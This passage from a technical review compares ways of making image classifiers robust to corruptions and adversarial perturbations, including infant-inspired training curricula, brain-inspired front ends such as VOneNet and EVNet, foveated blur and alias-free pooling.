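The colour schedule improved on full colour by 6.4 points, and the shuffled network achieved 3.5 of those points. A little over half of the benefit therefore came from seeing weakly coloured images at all, and the rest apparently from the order. The acuity schedule also beat its shuffled and reversed controls. These results contradict those of Katzhendler and Weinshall, who found that randomly mixing blurred and sharp faces worked better than showing the blurred ones first.

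The result from the reversed schedule is weaker evidence for the infant order. That network finished its training on nearly grey images, which prepared it badly for the coloured images it was tested on.

Some of the apparent benefit of order could come from SimCLR's temperature (τ). Cai and colleagues lowered it from 0.5 to 0.1 over the stages of the colour and acuity schedules, but they do not list the controls' temperatures, which may have differed. Temperature cannot explain all of the benefit, because the schedules also beat their controls with the second training method, DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2), whose temperatures stayed fixed.

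The full-colour control was also a weaker baseline than an ordinary SimCLR network. SimCLR normally distorts the colours of its training images, because otherwise a network can match two crops of a picture by their overall colour. Cai and colleagues left the colours unchanged in their full-colour control, so that network could use this shortcut. The colour schedule weakened the shortcut while the network was learning its first features.

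This may also be why colour mattered more here than in the DVD experiments. Most of the DVD networks learned from labels, and that kind of training does not reward matching pictures by their overall colour. The DVD baseline had also trained on some grey images, so restricting colour further could help less.

On the same ten categories, SimCLR with its standard augmentations and a longer training run did better than CATDiet, with an mCE of 64.1 compared with 72.3 and an accuracy of 81.0% compared with 72.4%. CATDiet alone is therefore not a replacement for ordinary training.

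Cai and colleagues report only a single mCE figure for the colour schedule, so it is unknown which corruptions account for its lower average. None of the 15 corruptions simply removes colour, so the gain does not come just from training on a corruption used in the test. Better handling of noise is a plausible explanation. The benchmark adds noise to each colour channel separately. A luminance filter averages the channels, which reduces the noise to about two-thirds of its strength in one channel, while a filter that subtracts green from red raises it to about 1.4 times that strength. A network that relies more on luminance might therefore cope better with noise, but the DVD network with only a colour limit hardly improved on noisy images, which is evidence against a general effect.

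### Infant video and the longer schedule

CombDiet uses CATDiet for the first 30% of training and standard augmentations for the rest. Throughout training, it also encourages similar responses to neighbouring frames. Cai and colleagues applied it to about 35,000 frames from SAYCam, a set of recordings from cameras that infants wore on their heads. The frames came from one child between the ages of 6 and 32 months.

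They then tested recognition of 26 categories in the child's videos and 15 overlapping categories from ImageNet. The table gives the mCE on corrupted versions of both. "Shuffled" means every batch in the first phase randomly mixed images from all the colour and acuity stages.

| Network | Infant video: CombDiet / shuffled / standard | ImageNet: CombDiet / shuffled / standard |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, transformer | 79.0 / 85.7 / 87.7 | 71.4 / 80.4 / 77.3 |
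| SimCLR, ResNet | 77.3 / 86.1 / 85.8 | 63.9 / 73.3 / 71.5 |
| DINO, transformer | 75.7 / 81.2 / 79.5 | 69.8 / 77.3 / 69.8 |
| DINO, ResNet | 80.7 / 101.1 / 92.0 | 66.5 / 88.7 / 78.4 |

CombDiet had the lowest corruption error in seven of the eight comparisons. In the eighth, which used the DINO transformer on ImageNet, it matched standard training on corrupted images but was less accurate on clean ones (65.6% versus 68.0%).

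Some of the lower corruption error reflects better recognition in general. For the SimCLR ResNet, accuracy on clean frames of the infant video rose from 55.1% to 63.1%, so lower error on corrupted frames would be expected. An experiment with ten categories of computer-generated toys is better evidence of robustness itself, because CombDiet and its shuffled version had almost the same accuracy on clean images (66.0% and 65.7%) but corruption errors of 47.1 and 61.5.

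The shuffled control is less informative with DINO. When Cai and colleagues trained on 50 categories of CO3D, the shuffled DINO transformer reached only 16.8% accuracy on clean images, compared with 80.2% for CombDiet and 80.4% for standard training. The training procedure seems to have failed, because mixing weak and full colour should not by itself make a network unable to recognise clean images. With SimCLR, the shuffled networks trained normally, and CombDiet still had a lower corruption error in every comparison.

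### Small tests and a missing control

The claim that CombDiet strengthens shape bias rests on very few images. Only three categories of the cue-conflict set overlap with the labelled infant video, which leaves about 30 images. The SimCLR ResNet scored 41.7% with CombDiet and 37.5% with standard training, which correspond to 10 and 9 images out of 24. The two DINO networks also improved by what appears to be a single image each, and the SimCLR transformer did not improve. All the scores were below 50%, so none of these networks classified images by shape more often than by texture.

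Results on black silhouettes of the same three categories were mixed. Accuracy rose from 46.7% to 63.0% for the DINO transformer, a difference of about five silhouettes. It stayed at 50.0% for the DINO ResNet, and the SimCLR ResNet seems to have done worse than with standard training. Cai and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they say that the human-like shape bias is even more pronounced on silhouettes.

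How CombDiet's effect on robustness changes with more categories depends on the network. For the SimCLR ResNet, CombDiet lowered corruption error by 5.6 points on ten CO3D categories and by 13.7 on 50. For the DINO ResNet, the gain shrank from 6.6 points to 0.4, and on 50 categories accuracy on clean images fell from 85.0% to 80.1%. For the SimCLR transformer, corruption error was slightly higher than with standard training on ten categories (68.0 compared with 67.8) but lower on 50. Even 50 categories are few compared with ImageNet's 1,000. With a small set, colour and coarse form may be enough to tell most categories apart, which could make starting with coarse images look more useful than it would be for a general classifier.

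It is hard to credit CombDiet's gains to its early limits on colour and acuity, because it also rewarded temporal continuity, meaning similar responses to neighbouring frames. Standard training had neither the limits nor the reward. One experiment suggests that temporal continuity matters a great deal. When Cai and colleagues paired each frame only with artificially warped versions of itself, the SimCLR ResNet's corruption error on ten CO3D categories rose from 58.4 to 73.0, which is worse than standard training, even though the early limits were still in place. Some of that increase might come from the warping itself rather than from the loss of real neighbouring frames.

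Comparing CombDiet with its shuffled version avoids this problem, provided that both used the temporal reward throughout, and it supports the claim about order. To measure how much the early restrictions add, Cai and colleagues would also need a network trained with standard augmentations and the temporal reward throughout, without weakened colour or blur at the start, but they do not report one. They caution that CombDiet suits video clips with one large, central object, and that its value for cluttered scenes is still an open question.

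## Limits built into the network instead of the training images

The schedules of Raj and colleagues and of Lu and colleagues restrict only the training images, so the finished network receives test images in full detail. Other researchers built limits into the classifier itself, so the limits apply to every image it processes. Some put a model of early brain areas in front of a CNN, some blur everything away from a point of gaze, and some remove high frequencies inside the network.

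### A fixed model of the visual cortex

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) observed that CNNs with a layer that better matched recordings from the primary visual cortex (V1) were also harder to fool with adversarial perturbations. They therefore replaced the first stage of a CNN with a model of V1, the VOneBlock, and called the result a VOneNet. Training on ordinary photographs adjusts the rest of the network but not the VOneBlock.

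The block first applies Gabor filters, which measure how well each small area of the image matches a grating that fades out towards its edges. The frequencies, orientations and sizes of these gratings follow measurements of real neurons. Half of the block's 512 channels then imitate simple cells by setting negative responses to zero. The other half imitate complex cells, which combine the responses a and b of two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart:

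√(a² + b²).

If a grating gives a = 1 and b = 0, shifting it by a quarter of a cycle gives a = 0 and b = 1 or −1, and the result is still 1. Complex cells therefore respond to a pattern regardless of its exact position.

Finally, the block adds random noise whose variance equals the average response, as in V1. *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2025) retrained a version in which the average response is 0.655 simulated nerve impulses, so the noise has a standard deviation of √0.655, or 0.81. This noise limits contrast sensitivity by hiding faint patterns. If a pattern raises a unit's response by only 0.08, later layers would have to average about 100 such units to make the noise as small as the signal.

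The filters also mildly limit acuity. In the original VOneNet, an image spans 8 degrees and the filters are tuned to frequencies between 0.5 and 5.6 cycles per degree, or about 4 to 45 cycles across the image. An image 224 pixels wide can hold up to 112 cycles. This upper limit does not explain the network's robustness to attacks. According to the survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), removing the high-frequency filters made the network handle blur better but white-box attacks worse.

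Dapello and colleagues report that VOneNets outperformed ordinary CNNs by 18% on a combined benchmark of white-box attacks and common corruptions, and the best competing methods by 3%. In a review published by NeurIPS (2020), one peer reviewer objected that the researchers cited the literature on the pitfalls of adversarial evaluation but did not act on it. Random noise is one such pitfall, because it can hide the gradient an attacker needs. Piper and colleagues later averaged the gradient over ten noise draws at each step of the attack. Increasing this to 64 draws lowered accuracy only marginally, which suggests that the noise was not simply hiding the gradient.

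### Adding the stages before the cortex

Signals from the eye reach V1 through a brain region called the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN). Piper and colleagues built the EVNet by putting a model of the retina and LGN, the SubcorticalBlock, in front of the VOneBlock. The SubcorticalBlock has three colour-sensitive channels for parvocellular cells and one colourless channel for magnocellular cells.

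The SubcorticalBlock first subtracts the average brightness of the image, m, from every pixel value x and divides by it:

(x − m)/m.

Halving the brightness of the whole image halves both x and m, so the result does not change. Each channel then applies a difference of Gaussians, which subtracts a wide blur from a narrow one. This suppresses evenly lit areas and the finest detail, leaving intermediate frequencies.

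The next step, contrast normalisation, divides each response by a measure of the contrast around it:

response / (c₅₀ + local contrast)ⁿ.

Here c₅₀ and n are constants that control how strongly the step compresses high contrast. Suppose n = 1, c₅₀ = 0.2 and the local contrast equals the response. A weak response of 0.05 becomes 0.20 and a strong one of 0.40 becomes 0.67, so an eightfold difference shrinks to about threefold. The DVD contrast threshold has almost the opposite effect, because it deletes weak patterns and leaves strong ones intact. Results from EVNets therefore don't show whether a contrast limit like DVD's works when it is permanent.

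The block also adds noise. Piper and colleagues set the block's constants by searching for values that reproduced six average properties of LGN cells, such as the size of their receptive fields. They did not tune the constants for robustness. They then trained three copies of each network on ImageNet.

| Test | Ordinary ResNet-50 | VOneNet | EVNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75.4% | 72.9% | 70.4% |
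| Noise | 29.2% | 35.9% | 39.6% |
| Blur | 34.6% | 34.8% | 37.5% |
| Weather | 36.1% | 32.6% | 30.6% |
| Digital | 49.5% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Average over all corruptions | 38.8% | 40.4% | 41.9% |
| PGD attack, ε = 1/1020 | 23.4% | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| PGD attack, ε = 1/255 | 0.4% | 30.4% | 38.8% |
| PGD attack, ε = 4/255 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Shape bias | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

The averages over all corruptions are about a point higher than the averages of the four families' figures, but the networks rank in the same order either way.

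Piper and colleagues report an improvement of 9.3 points on a score that averages results on attacks, corruptions and changes of style such as drawings. About 70% of that gain comes from the attacks. The EVNet gained 3.1 points on corruptions and lost 5.0 on clean images. The front ends helped most with noise, which is unsurprising for networks trained with internal noise, but made weather effects harder to handle.

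The internal noise may also explain part of the loss on weather effects. Fog and similar effects reduce contrast, which weakens the responses of the Gabor filters. Because the variance of the noise equals the average response, the signal-to-noise ratio is the square root of that response. If contrast falls to a quarter, the average response drops from 0.655 to about 0.16 and the ratio from 0.81 to 0.40. Noise is at most part of the reason, because the strong blur of Jang and Tong added no noise and also failed to help with weather.

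Piper and colleagues also retrained the EVNet with one part removed at a time. Removing contrast normalisation barely changed accuracy on clean, corrupted or attacked images. Removing the VOneBlock raised accuracy slightly on clean and corrupted images (to 71.6% and 42.7%) and lowered it by two points on attacked ones. When they removed the noise from the SubcorticalBlock and increased it in the VOneBlock to compensate, accuracy on a smaller set of weak attacks fell from 53.8% to 48.5%, while accuracy on corrupted images stayed the same. Where the noise enters the network evidently matters, at least for attacks.

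Removing the parvocellular channels, which left only coarse, colourless input, raised shape bias from 0.49 to 0.78 but lowered accuracy from 41.9% to 34.9% on corrupted images and from 70.5% to 60.7% on clean ones. A network can therefore gain a strong shape bias while losing robustness, which counts against Lu and colleagues' view that robustness follows naturally from the use of shape.

Training with altered images gives much larger gains on corruptions. PRIME, which applies randomly generated transformations to the training images, raised an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted images to 52.6% and kept its accuracy on clean images at 76.0%. Adding the EVNet front end to PRIME improved corruption accuracy by only 0.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by four points, but it raised average accuracy under attack from 14.3% to 30.7%. Someone concerned only with corruptions therefore has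 little reason to add the front end to a good augmentation method.

An earlier version had looked more useful against corruptions. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) used images 64 pixels wide from 200 categories. With a ResNet-18, the combined front end raised corruption accuracy by 18.1% relative to the ordinary network and kept 96% of its clean accuracy. The retinal part alone, which added no noise, gave a 12.7% gain, so noise is not the only useful component.

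This version improved robustness to all four families of corruption, including weather. It adjusted brightness relative to the surrounding area instead of the whole image, which might help with uneven haze or snow, but the datasets and networks also differed. Of the four families, blur was the ResNet-18 version's worst and the VGG-16 version's best. The effect of a front end on a particular corruption therefore depends on the network behind it.

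### Do ordinary networks develop a contrast sensitivity function?

If training alone gave a network human-like sensitivity to different frequencies, there would be less need to build it in. *Contrast Sensitivity Functions in Autoencoders* (2021) cites two groups that reported complementary results on contrast sensitivity functions (CSFs) emerging in deep networks. One group studied CNNs trained for low-level tasks, which concern the image itself rather than the objects in it.

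Nobody can ask a network whether it detects a grating, so researchers need another measure. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* uses noise patterns of controlled spatial frequency, all with the same low contrast of 5%. For each frequency f, it compares the network's last-layer responses R to the pattern and to a flat image of the same average colour:

S(f) = ‖R(pattern) − R(flat)‖.

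S(f) is the Euclidean distance between the two sets of responses. Plotting S(f) against frequency gives a curve for brightness. Repeating the procedure with coloured patterns gives one for red-green and one for yellow-blue.

Such a curve differs from a human CSF, which is based on detection thresholds. A conventional network has no internal noise, so even a grating of 0.01% contrast changes its responses slightly, and it has no detection threshold. A curve with a human-like shape shows that a network responds most to intermediate frequencies, but not that it is insensitive to the faint patterns people miss. Adding a contrast limit could therefore still have an effect even if the shapes matched perfectly. A perfect match would also not establish robustness, because an adversarial perturbation can combine many faint changes at the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive.

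### Blurring everything away from the point of gaze

*Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (Shah and Raj, 2023) uses R-Blur to imitate the coarseness of peripheral vision. R-Blur alters each image before it reaches the network, during both training and inference.

R-Blur first adds Gaussian noise, then makes a coloured and a grey copy of the image. It measures how far each pixel is from the point of gaze as the larger of the horizontal and vertical distances, divided by the image width W. In an image 224 pixels wide, a pixel 56 columns and 20 rows away has a distance of 56/224, or 0.25. From this distance, R-Blur estimates the acuity D of colour vision and of grey vision, and blurs each copy with

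σ = 0.05 × W × (1 − D).

With W = 224, an acuity of 1 gives no blur and an acuity of 0.5 gives σ = 5.6. The strongest blur has σ = 10.9, which halves the amplitude of a pattern with about four cycles across the image. This is more blur than in DVD's newborn stage. Finally, R-Blur averages the two copies, weighting each by its acuity. If colour acuity is 0.04 and grey acuity is 0.12, a quarter of the pixel's value comes from the coloured copy and the rest from the grey one. The image therefore loses detail and colour towards the edges.

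During training, Shah and Raj chose a random point of gaze for each group of 32 images and also varied the size of the sharp region. For testing, they used DeepGaze III, a model that predicts where people look, to choose five points, and averaged the network's outputs over them. The table gives results for an 18-layer ResNet variant and includes a network trained on adversarial perturbations for comparison. The attack results use Auto-PGD, a stronger form of PGD, and are averaged over several attack sizes.

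| Network | ImageNet: clean / corrupted / attacked | Ecoset: clean / corrupted / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.3% / 33.6% / 0.1% | 71.2% / 39.4% / 0.8% |
| VOneBlock | 68.7% / 35.8% / 11.9% | 72.0% / 40.7% / 16.1% |
| R-Blur | 60.5% / 39.0% / 17.2% | 63.3% / 45.6% / 23.8% |
| Adversarial training | 61.3% / 34.2% / 43.5% | 61.1% / 38.5% / 47.5% |

R-Blur did best on corrupted images. Shah and Raj left Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur out of this test because R-Blur applies similar changes itself, but it did particularly well on the remaining types of noise. It lowered clean accuracy by eight to ten points, about as much as adversarial training did. The table also supports the VOneNet results, since an independent group found that the VOneBlock gave a small gain on corruptions and a larger one under attack.

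Training on Gaussian noise could explain much of R-Blur's advantage on noisy images. Shah and Raj argue that it cannot be the only cause, because robustness to one type of noise does not usually carry over to others. But the squares of Gaussian noise that Zhang and colleagues added in training improved accuracy on all four types of pixel noise. Shah and Raj do not report corruption results for a network trained with R-Blur's noise but not its blur, which would show how much the noise contributes.

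They did remove the components one at a time when testing against attacks, using ten ecoset categories. Noise during training contributed most, then the blur that grows with distance, then the use of several points of gaze. Keeping full colour reduced robustness only slightly. Replacing the gradual blur with a uniform one of σ = 10.5, which left no part of the image sharp, lowered clean accuracy and hardly helped against attacks.

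The blur appeared to contribute more to robustness in a separate test. Shah and Raj calculated certified accuracy, the share of images for which a statistical test shows, with at least 99.9% confidence, that the classifier's answer is correct and stays the same under any perturbation up to a given Euclidean length. R-Blur trained without noise reached more than half the certified accuracy of the version trained with noise. Compared with a network trained with noise alone, R-Blur with noise was slightly worse for perturbations up to a length of 0.5 and more than ten percentage points better near 1.0 on ImageNet. These figures come from 200 images per dataset.

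Better choices of gaze might recover some of the lost clean accuracy. When Shah and Raj tried 49 gaze points on each image and counted the answer as correct if any of them worked, clean accuracy on ImageNet rose by ten percentage points, roughly to the level of the ordinary network. This estimate is generous, because 49 attempts give any classifier more chances to be right by luck. In the attack tests, they chose the gaze points on the unaltered images and kept them fixed, so an attacker could not gain anything by shifting the model's gaze to an unhelpful spot.

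### How shrinking an image creates false patterns

A CNN repeatedly shrinks its feature maps, the grids of responses that each layer produces, often by keeping only every second value in each row and column. This can turn fine patterns into coarse ones that were not in the image, an error called aliasing.

Take two waves along a row of pixels, a fine one with 0.4 cycles per pixel and a coarse one with 0.1.

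| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine wave (f = 0.4) | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.00 | −0.81 |
| Coarse wave (f = 0.1) | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1.00 | −0.81 |

The waves are different, but they have the same values at positions 0, 2, 4 and 6, so they become identical once the network discards the odd positions. In general, keeping every second value makes a frequency f above 0.25 look like 0.5 − f.

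Aliasing matters for robustness because noise and many adversarial perturbations contain a lot of high frequencies. It can turn these into coarse patterns, which later layers may process as part of an object's shape. It also makes a network sensitive to tiny shifts of the image. For example, if a row of values alternates between 1 and 0, keeping every second value gives all ones or all zeros, and shifting the image by one pixel can switch between the two.

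*FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (Grabinski, Jung and colleagues, 2022) built on the group's earlier finding that networks robust to attacks show less aliasing. To prevent aliasing, its layer applies a Fourier transform to each feature map, keeps only frequencies below 0.25 cycles per pixel, and converts the result back into a map of half the width and height. A 32 × 32 map becomes a 16 × 16 map with at most eight cycles across it. Blurring before shrinking only reduces aliasing, because blur weakens high frequencies without removing them completely. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) had already described a layer that cuts off high frequencies in a similar way. DVD's frequency pooling is a different operation that shares information between neighbouring frequencies in the training images and does not shrink anything.

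FrequencyLowCut pooling is a much weaker limit than blurring the image, because the network can still use texture. The layers before the pooling receive every detail and can respond to fur, for example, with a high value across the whole furry area. The pooling removes the individual hairs but keeps this response, which is a coarse pattern.

### Alias-free pooling and adversarial training

By itself, the new layer changed little. Grabinski and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 variant on ordinary CIFAR-10 images for the first two rows of the table, and on images perturbed with FGSM at ε = 8/255 for the other rows. The attack in the table is PGD with the same ε.

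| Training | Pooling | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.4% | – |
| Ordinary | FrequencyLowCut | 94.7% | 74.7% | – |
| FGSM | Ordinary | 90.8% | 71.8% | 0.2% |
| FGSM, stopped early | Ordinary | 82.9% | 71.8% | 11.8% |
| FGSM | FrequencyLowCut | 84.8% | 76.2% | 38.4% |

The layer raised the ordinarily trained network's accuracy from 7.2% to 10.0% against a much weaker PGD attack with ε = 1/255. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that removing aliasing is not enough to make a network robust. The layer did make predictions steadier under small image shifts, raising the share that stayed the same from 86.5% to 94.5%.

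The layer made a large difference in training with FGSM, which is fast but prone to catastrophic overfitting. When this happens, the network becomes robust only to the one-step attack it trains on. With ordinary pooling, the network correctly classified 90.4% of images perturbed with FGSM but almost none perturbed with PGD, a stronger attack. With FrequencyLowCut pooling, accuracy fell to 58.3% under FGSM but rose to 38.4% under PGD. The layer increased training time per epoch by only about a quarter, whereas training on PGD perturbations took more than four times as long as training on FGSM ones.

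The corruption results are less convincing. FrequencyLowCut pooling with FGSM training beat the ordinary network by 1.8 points on corrupted images but did more than ten points worse on clean ones. With a wider network, it scored 75.4% on corrupted images, below the 77.3% for FGSM training with ordinary pooling, although Grabinski and colleagues describe a substantial boost for this network too. On CIFAR-100, it improved accuracy on both clean and corrupted images by about three points. Grabinski and colleagues report only averages over the corruption types, so it is unclear whether the layer helps most with noise, as the theory of aliasing would suggest.

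The method also works at the larger scale of ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 with FrequencyLowCut pooling and FGSM training reached 63.5% accuracy on clean images and 27.3% under attack at ε = 4/255. The ordinary network scored 76.5% and 0%.

### Permanent and temporary limits compared

The next table compares the permanent limits with the Visual Acuity Curriculum (VAC). Each figure is the change in percentage points relative to an ordinary network from the same experiment.

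| Method | Network and data | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Extra work in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOneNet | ResNet-50, ImageNet | −2.5 | +1.6 | fixed filters and noise |
| EVNet | ResNet-50, ImageNet | −5.0 | +3.1 | two fixed front ends and noise |
| R-Blur | ResNet-18 variant, ImageNet | −9.8 | +5.4 | gaze prediction, blur and five runs of the network |
| FrequencyLowCut pooling | ResNet-18 variant, CIFAR-10 | −0.4 | +0.3 | a Fourier transform and its inverse at each shrinking step |
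| VAC | ResNet-18, ImageNet-100 | −2.1 | +4.4 | none |
| VAC | ResNet-50, ImageNet-100 | −5.0 | +2.8 | none |

The experiments used different images and networks, so small differences between rows are not meaningful. But for the same loss of clean accuracy, a permanent limit does not seem to make a classifier more robust to corruptions than limiting only the training images, and it makes the classifier slower or more complicated to use. DVD-P even avoided the loss of clean accuracy. The stronger argument for permanent limits is accuracy under adversarial attack, though much of that benefit comes from internal noise in both EVNets and R-Blur.

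It is also unclear whether a limit has to remain in place after training. A VOneNet cannot work without its front end, because the later layers have learned to use its output. R-Blur produces an ordinary image, so Shah and Raj could have removed it for testing, but they report only how accuracy changed with the size of the sharp region. For both clean and attacked images, accuracy peaked when this region was 48 pixels wide, less than 5% of the image's area. A larger region gave the network more detail but reduced accuracy, perhaps because the network had adapted to blurred surroundings. Jang and Tong's network, by contrast, needed no added blur at test time after training on a mixture of sharp images and images blurred towards the edges. Including some fully sharp images in R-Blur's training might therefore allow the blur to be removed afterwards.

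## How much protection against adversarial perturbations

The permanent limits in VOneNets and R-Blur helped most against adversarial perturbations. Limits that apply only during training seem to help too. Lu and colleagues and Raj and colleagues both found their networks harder to fool than ordinary ones, although neither DVD nor the Visual Acuity Curriculum (VAC) trains on adversarial images. The value of this protection depends on how strong the attacks were, and those on DVD were very weak.

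### A quarter of a grey level

Lu and colleagues attacked the baseline and DVD-B with FGSM, FGM and PGD, each at five strengths. The table gives accuracy at the highest strength, averaged over three training runs.

| Attack | What ε limits | Largest ε | Baseline | DVD-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | change to each colour value | 0.001 | 17% | 40% |
| FGM | Euclidean length of the whole change | 0.3 | 13% | 32% |
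| PGD | change to each colour value | 0.001 | 11% | 39% |

If these tests used ecoset pictures, DVD-B kept about two-thirds of its clean accuracy under PGD, and the baseline kept about a sixth. The difference is large, but the perturbation was tiny. Lu and colleagues do not state the scale of their colour values, but they list 0.001 with 1/255 and 4/255 as settings for adversarial training, and those fractions make sense only on a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level, the smallest step between two brightness values in an ordinary image file. Saving the altered picture in such a file would round the perturbation away, so an attacker would have to feed the unrounded numbers directly into the network.

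The next table puts this ε beside others in the literature, assuming the same scale throughout.

| Test | ε | Grey levels | Multiple of DVD's largest ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVD; Jang and Tong's strong blur | 0.001 | 0.26 | 1 |
| VAC on CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 2 | 8 |
| Usual ImageNet test | 4/255 | 4 | 16 |
| Usual CIFAR-10 test | 8/255 | 8 | 31 |

At the same ε, Jang and Tong's strong blur added only six percentage points of accuracy under PGD attack. The two studies used different networks and images, but DVD probably protects better than blur alone at this ε.

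Accuracy on the usual ImageNet robustness test is hard to predict from either result. DVD-B still classified 39% of the pictures correctly when PGD could perturb them by up to 0.001, but the usual test allows perturbations of 4/255, about 16 times as large. The VOneNet's accuracy fell from 62.6% at almost the same ε as DVD's to 1.2% at 4/255. DVD-B started from a lower figure, so its accuracy at 4/255 could well be close to zero. Lu and colleagues trained comparison networks on perturbations of that size but did not report an attack of that size on DVD.

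### Which limit helped, and how it might work

The three limits ranked much as they did for shape bias. Among networks trained with a single limit, the one with the contrast limit resisted attacks best, and the network trained with all three limits did better still. Protection also increased from DVD-P to DVD-B to DVD-S. Each comparison used one training run per network.

Under the most plausible reading of DVD's formula, the contrast limit kept gratings with a contrast of 0.2% (an amplitude of 0.001 on a mean brightness of 0.5) out of the training images until well after the simulated age of 12. The network may have learned to ignore gratings that faint, but-first layer filters respond in proportion to a grating's amplitude, so a filter that responds to a strong grating also responds, more weakly, to a faint one of the same frequency. The network could suppress the weak response only in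 a later step, for example by setting everything below some level to zero. Lu and colleagues did not test whether DVD networks learn to do this. The contrast limit may instead have led the networks to rely on fewer frequencies, or to need a larger change before switching to another answer.

### Searching for an error and adding noise

The black-box attacks that Lu and colleagues report use only random noise. The term usually refers to an attacker who submits images and uses the network's outputs to search for an error. At the highest severity, DVD-B was about 50% more accurate than the baseline under Gaussian and uniform noise and about three times as accurate under impulse noise.

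A simple calculation shows how much weaker random noise is than a search. Suppose that the lead of the correct answer over its nearest rival is a weighted sum of the n colour values, with all weights of the same size w but different signs. An attacker who knows the signs can make every change count against the correct answer and reduce its lead by

n × ε × w.

If the signs of the changes are random, most of their effects cancel, and the typical effect is only

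√n × ε × w.

A 224 × 224 colour image has n = 150,528 values, and the square root of n is about 388. Random noise would therefore have to be about 388 times as large as an adversarial perturbation to have the same effect.

Real networks are not weighted sums, but the perturbation strengths in the DVD tests are consistent with this explanation. A PGD perturbation with ε = 0.001 has a Euclidean length of at most 0.39 in an image of this size. The strongest random noise has an amplitude of 100. If that is also a Euclidean length, as the name "L2-based" suggests, the noise changes a typical colour value by about 66 grey levels, which is plainly visible. The results are evidence that DVD helps with noisy images, but they don't show that it withstands an attacker.

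### Comparison with adversarial training

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed pictures throughout. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average, over the training pictures, of

max L(x + δ, y; θ), with every value of δ between −ε and ε.

An attack such as PGD approximates the maximum by searching for the most damaging perturbation δ, and the training step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed picture. As the weights change, old perturbations lose their effect, so the program has to search again. Each step of PGD requires a gradient, which takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so a seven-step search makes training take about eight times as much computation.

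Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 adversarially with ε = 0.001, 1/255 and 4/255. These networks did well against related white-box attacks, but DVD-B was about twice as accurate under strong impulse noise. Among ordinary types of image damage, adversarial training did better on JPEG compression, while DVD-B did as well or better on most others. The adversarially trained network also had a lower shape bias than any version of DVD and took 4.62 times as long to train as DVD-B.

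Lu and colleagues conclude that DVD is a competitive alternative. That is reasonable for noisy or degraded pictures but not for deliberate attacks, because the comparison stopped at ε = 0.001, a sixteenth of the perturbation that one of the adversarially trained networks was trained to resist. The longer training for that network, and for those at the two higher training strengths, is easier to justify if it protects against perturbations on which DVD has no published result.

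*RobustBench*, a benchmark by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, shows what adversarial training can achieve on ImageNet at ε = 4/255. The newest ImageNet entries among its downloadable models date from 2024.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| Swin-L, a large transformer (best in the list) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

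With the same architecture as DVD's main networks, adversarial training raises accuracy on perturbed images from zero to about 35% but lowers accuracy on clean images by 12.5 points. The best network avoids most of that loss by being much larger. According to *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), larger networks also produced impressive results in other work on ImageNet, while record results on CIFAR-10 relied on 50 million additional images. Few people who train a classifier have the resources for either. Even the best network fails on about 40% of images under changes of at most four grey levels.

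Lu and colleagues are right that protection against adversarial attacks does not extend to every kind of image corruption. Croce and colleagues give an example in which an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures in the thickest simulated fog, while three adversarially trained networks correctly classified only 22.0% to 38.8%. However, adversarial training does improve average accuracy across all CIFAR-10 corruptions.

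### The Visual Acuity Curriculum under attack

In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, Raj and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using PGD with ε = 2/255. They report the attack success rate, which usually means the share of correctly classified pictures that the attack turns into errors. On that definition, accuracy under attack is

(1 − clean error) × (1 − attack success rate).

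For ordinary training this gives 0.9457 × 0.4569, or 43.2%. The last column of the table applies the formula to all the networks.

| Training | Attack success, without → with VAC | Accuracy under attack, without → with VAC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.31% → 50.37% | 43.2% → 46.3% |
| MixUp | 68.01% → 57.89% | 30.6% → 39.7% |
| CutMix | 73.55% → 69.39% | 25.4% → 29.1% |
| RandAugment | 52.06% → 49.04% | 45.6% → 47.9% |
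| AutoAugment | 52.82% → 45.79% | 44.9% → 50.9% |
| Adversarial training | 21.01% → 21.36% | 74.1% → 71.6% |

VAC alone lowered the attack success rate by about four percentage points. Curriculum by Smoothing, which blurs the network's features, lowered it further, to 46.23%, although it increased errors on corrupted images. MixUp reduced errors on corrupted images but increased them under attack. FixRes, which moves from low to higher resolution without replay, was also easier to attack than the ordinary network, with a success rate of 59.24%. A method's results on common corruptions therefore don't reliably predict its results under attack.

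Adding VAC to adversarial training hardly changed attack success but raised clean error, so accuracy under attack fell by about 2.5 points. Adversarial training alone beat VAC alone on every measure in these experiments, with slightly fewer errors on clean and corrupted pictures and less than half the attack success rate. VAC's remaining advantage is that it takes little compute.

Raj and colleagues did not report an attack on the network trained with a constant 20% of blurred images, so it is unclear whether VAC's small gain depends on the early deficit.

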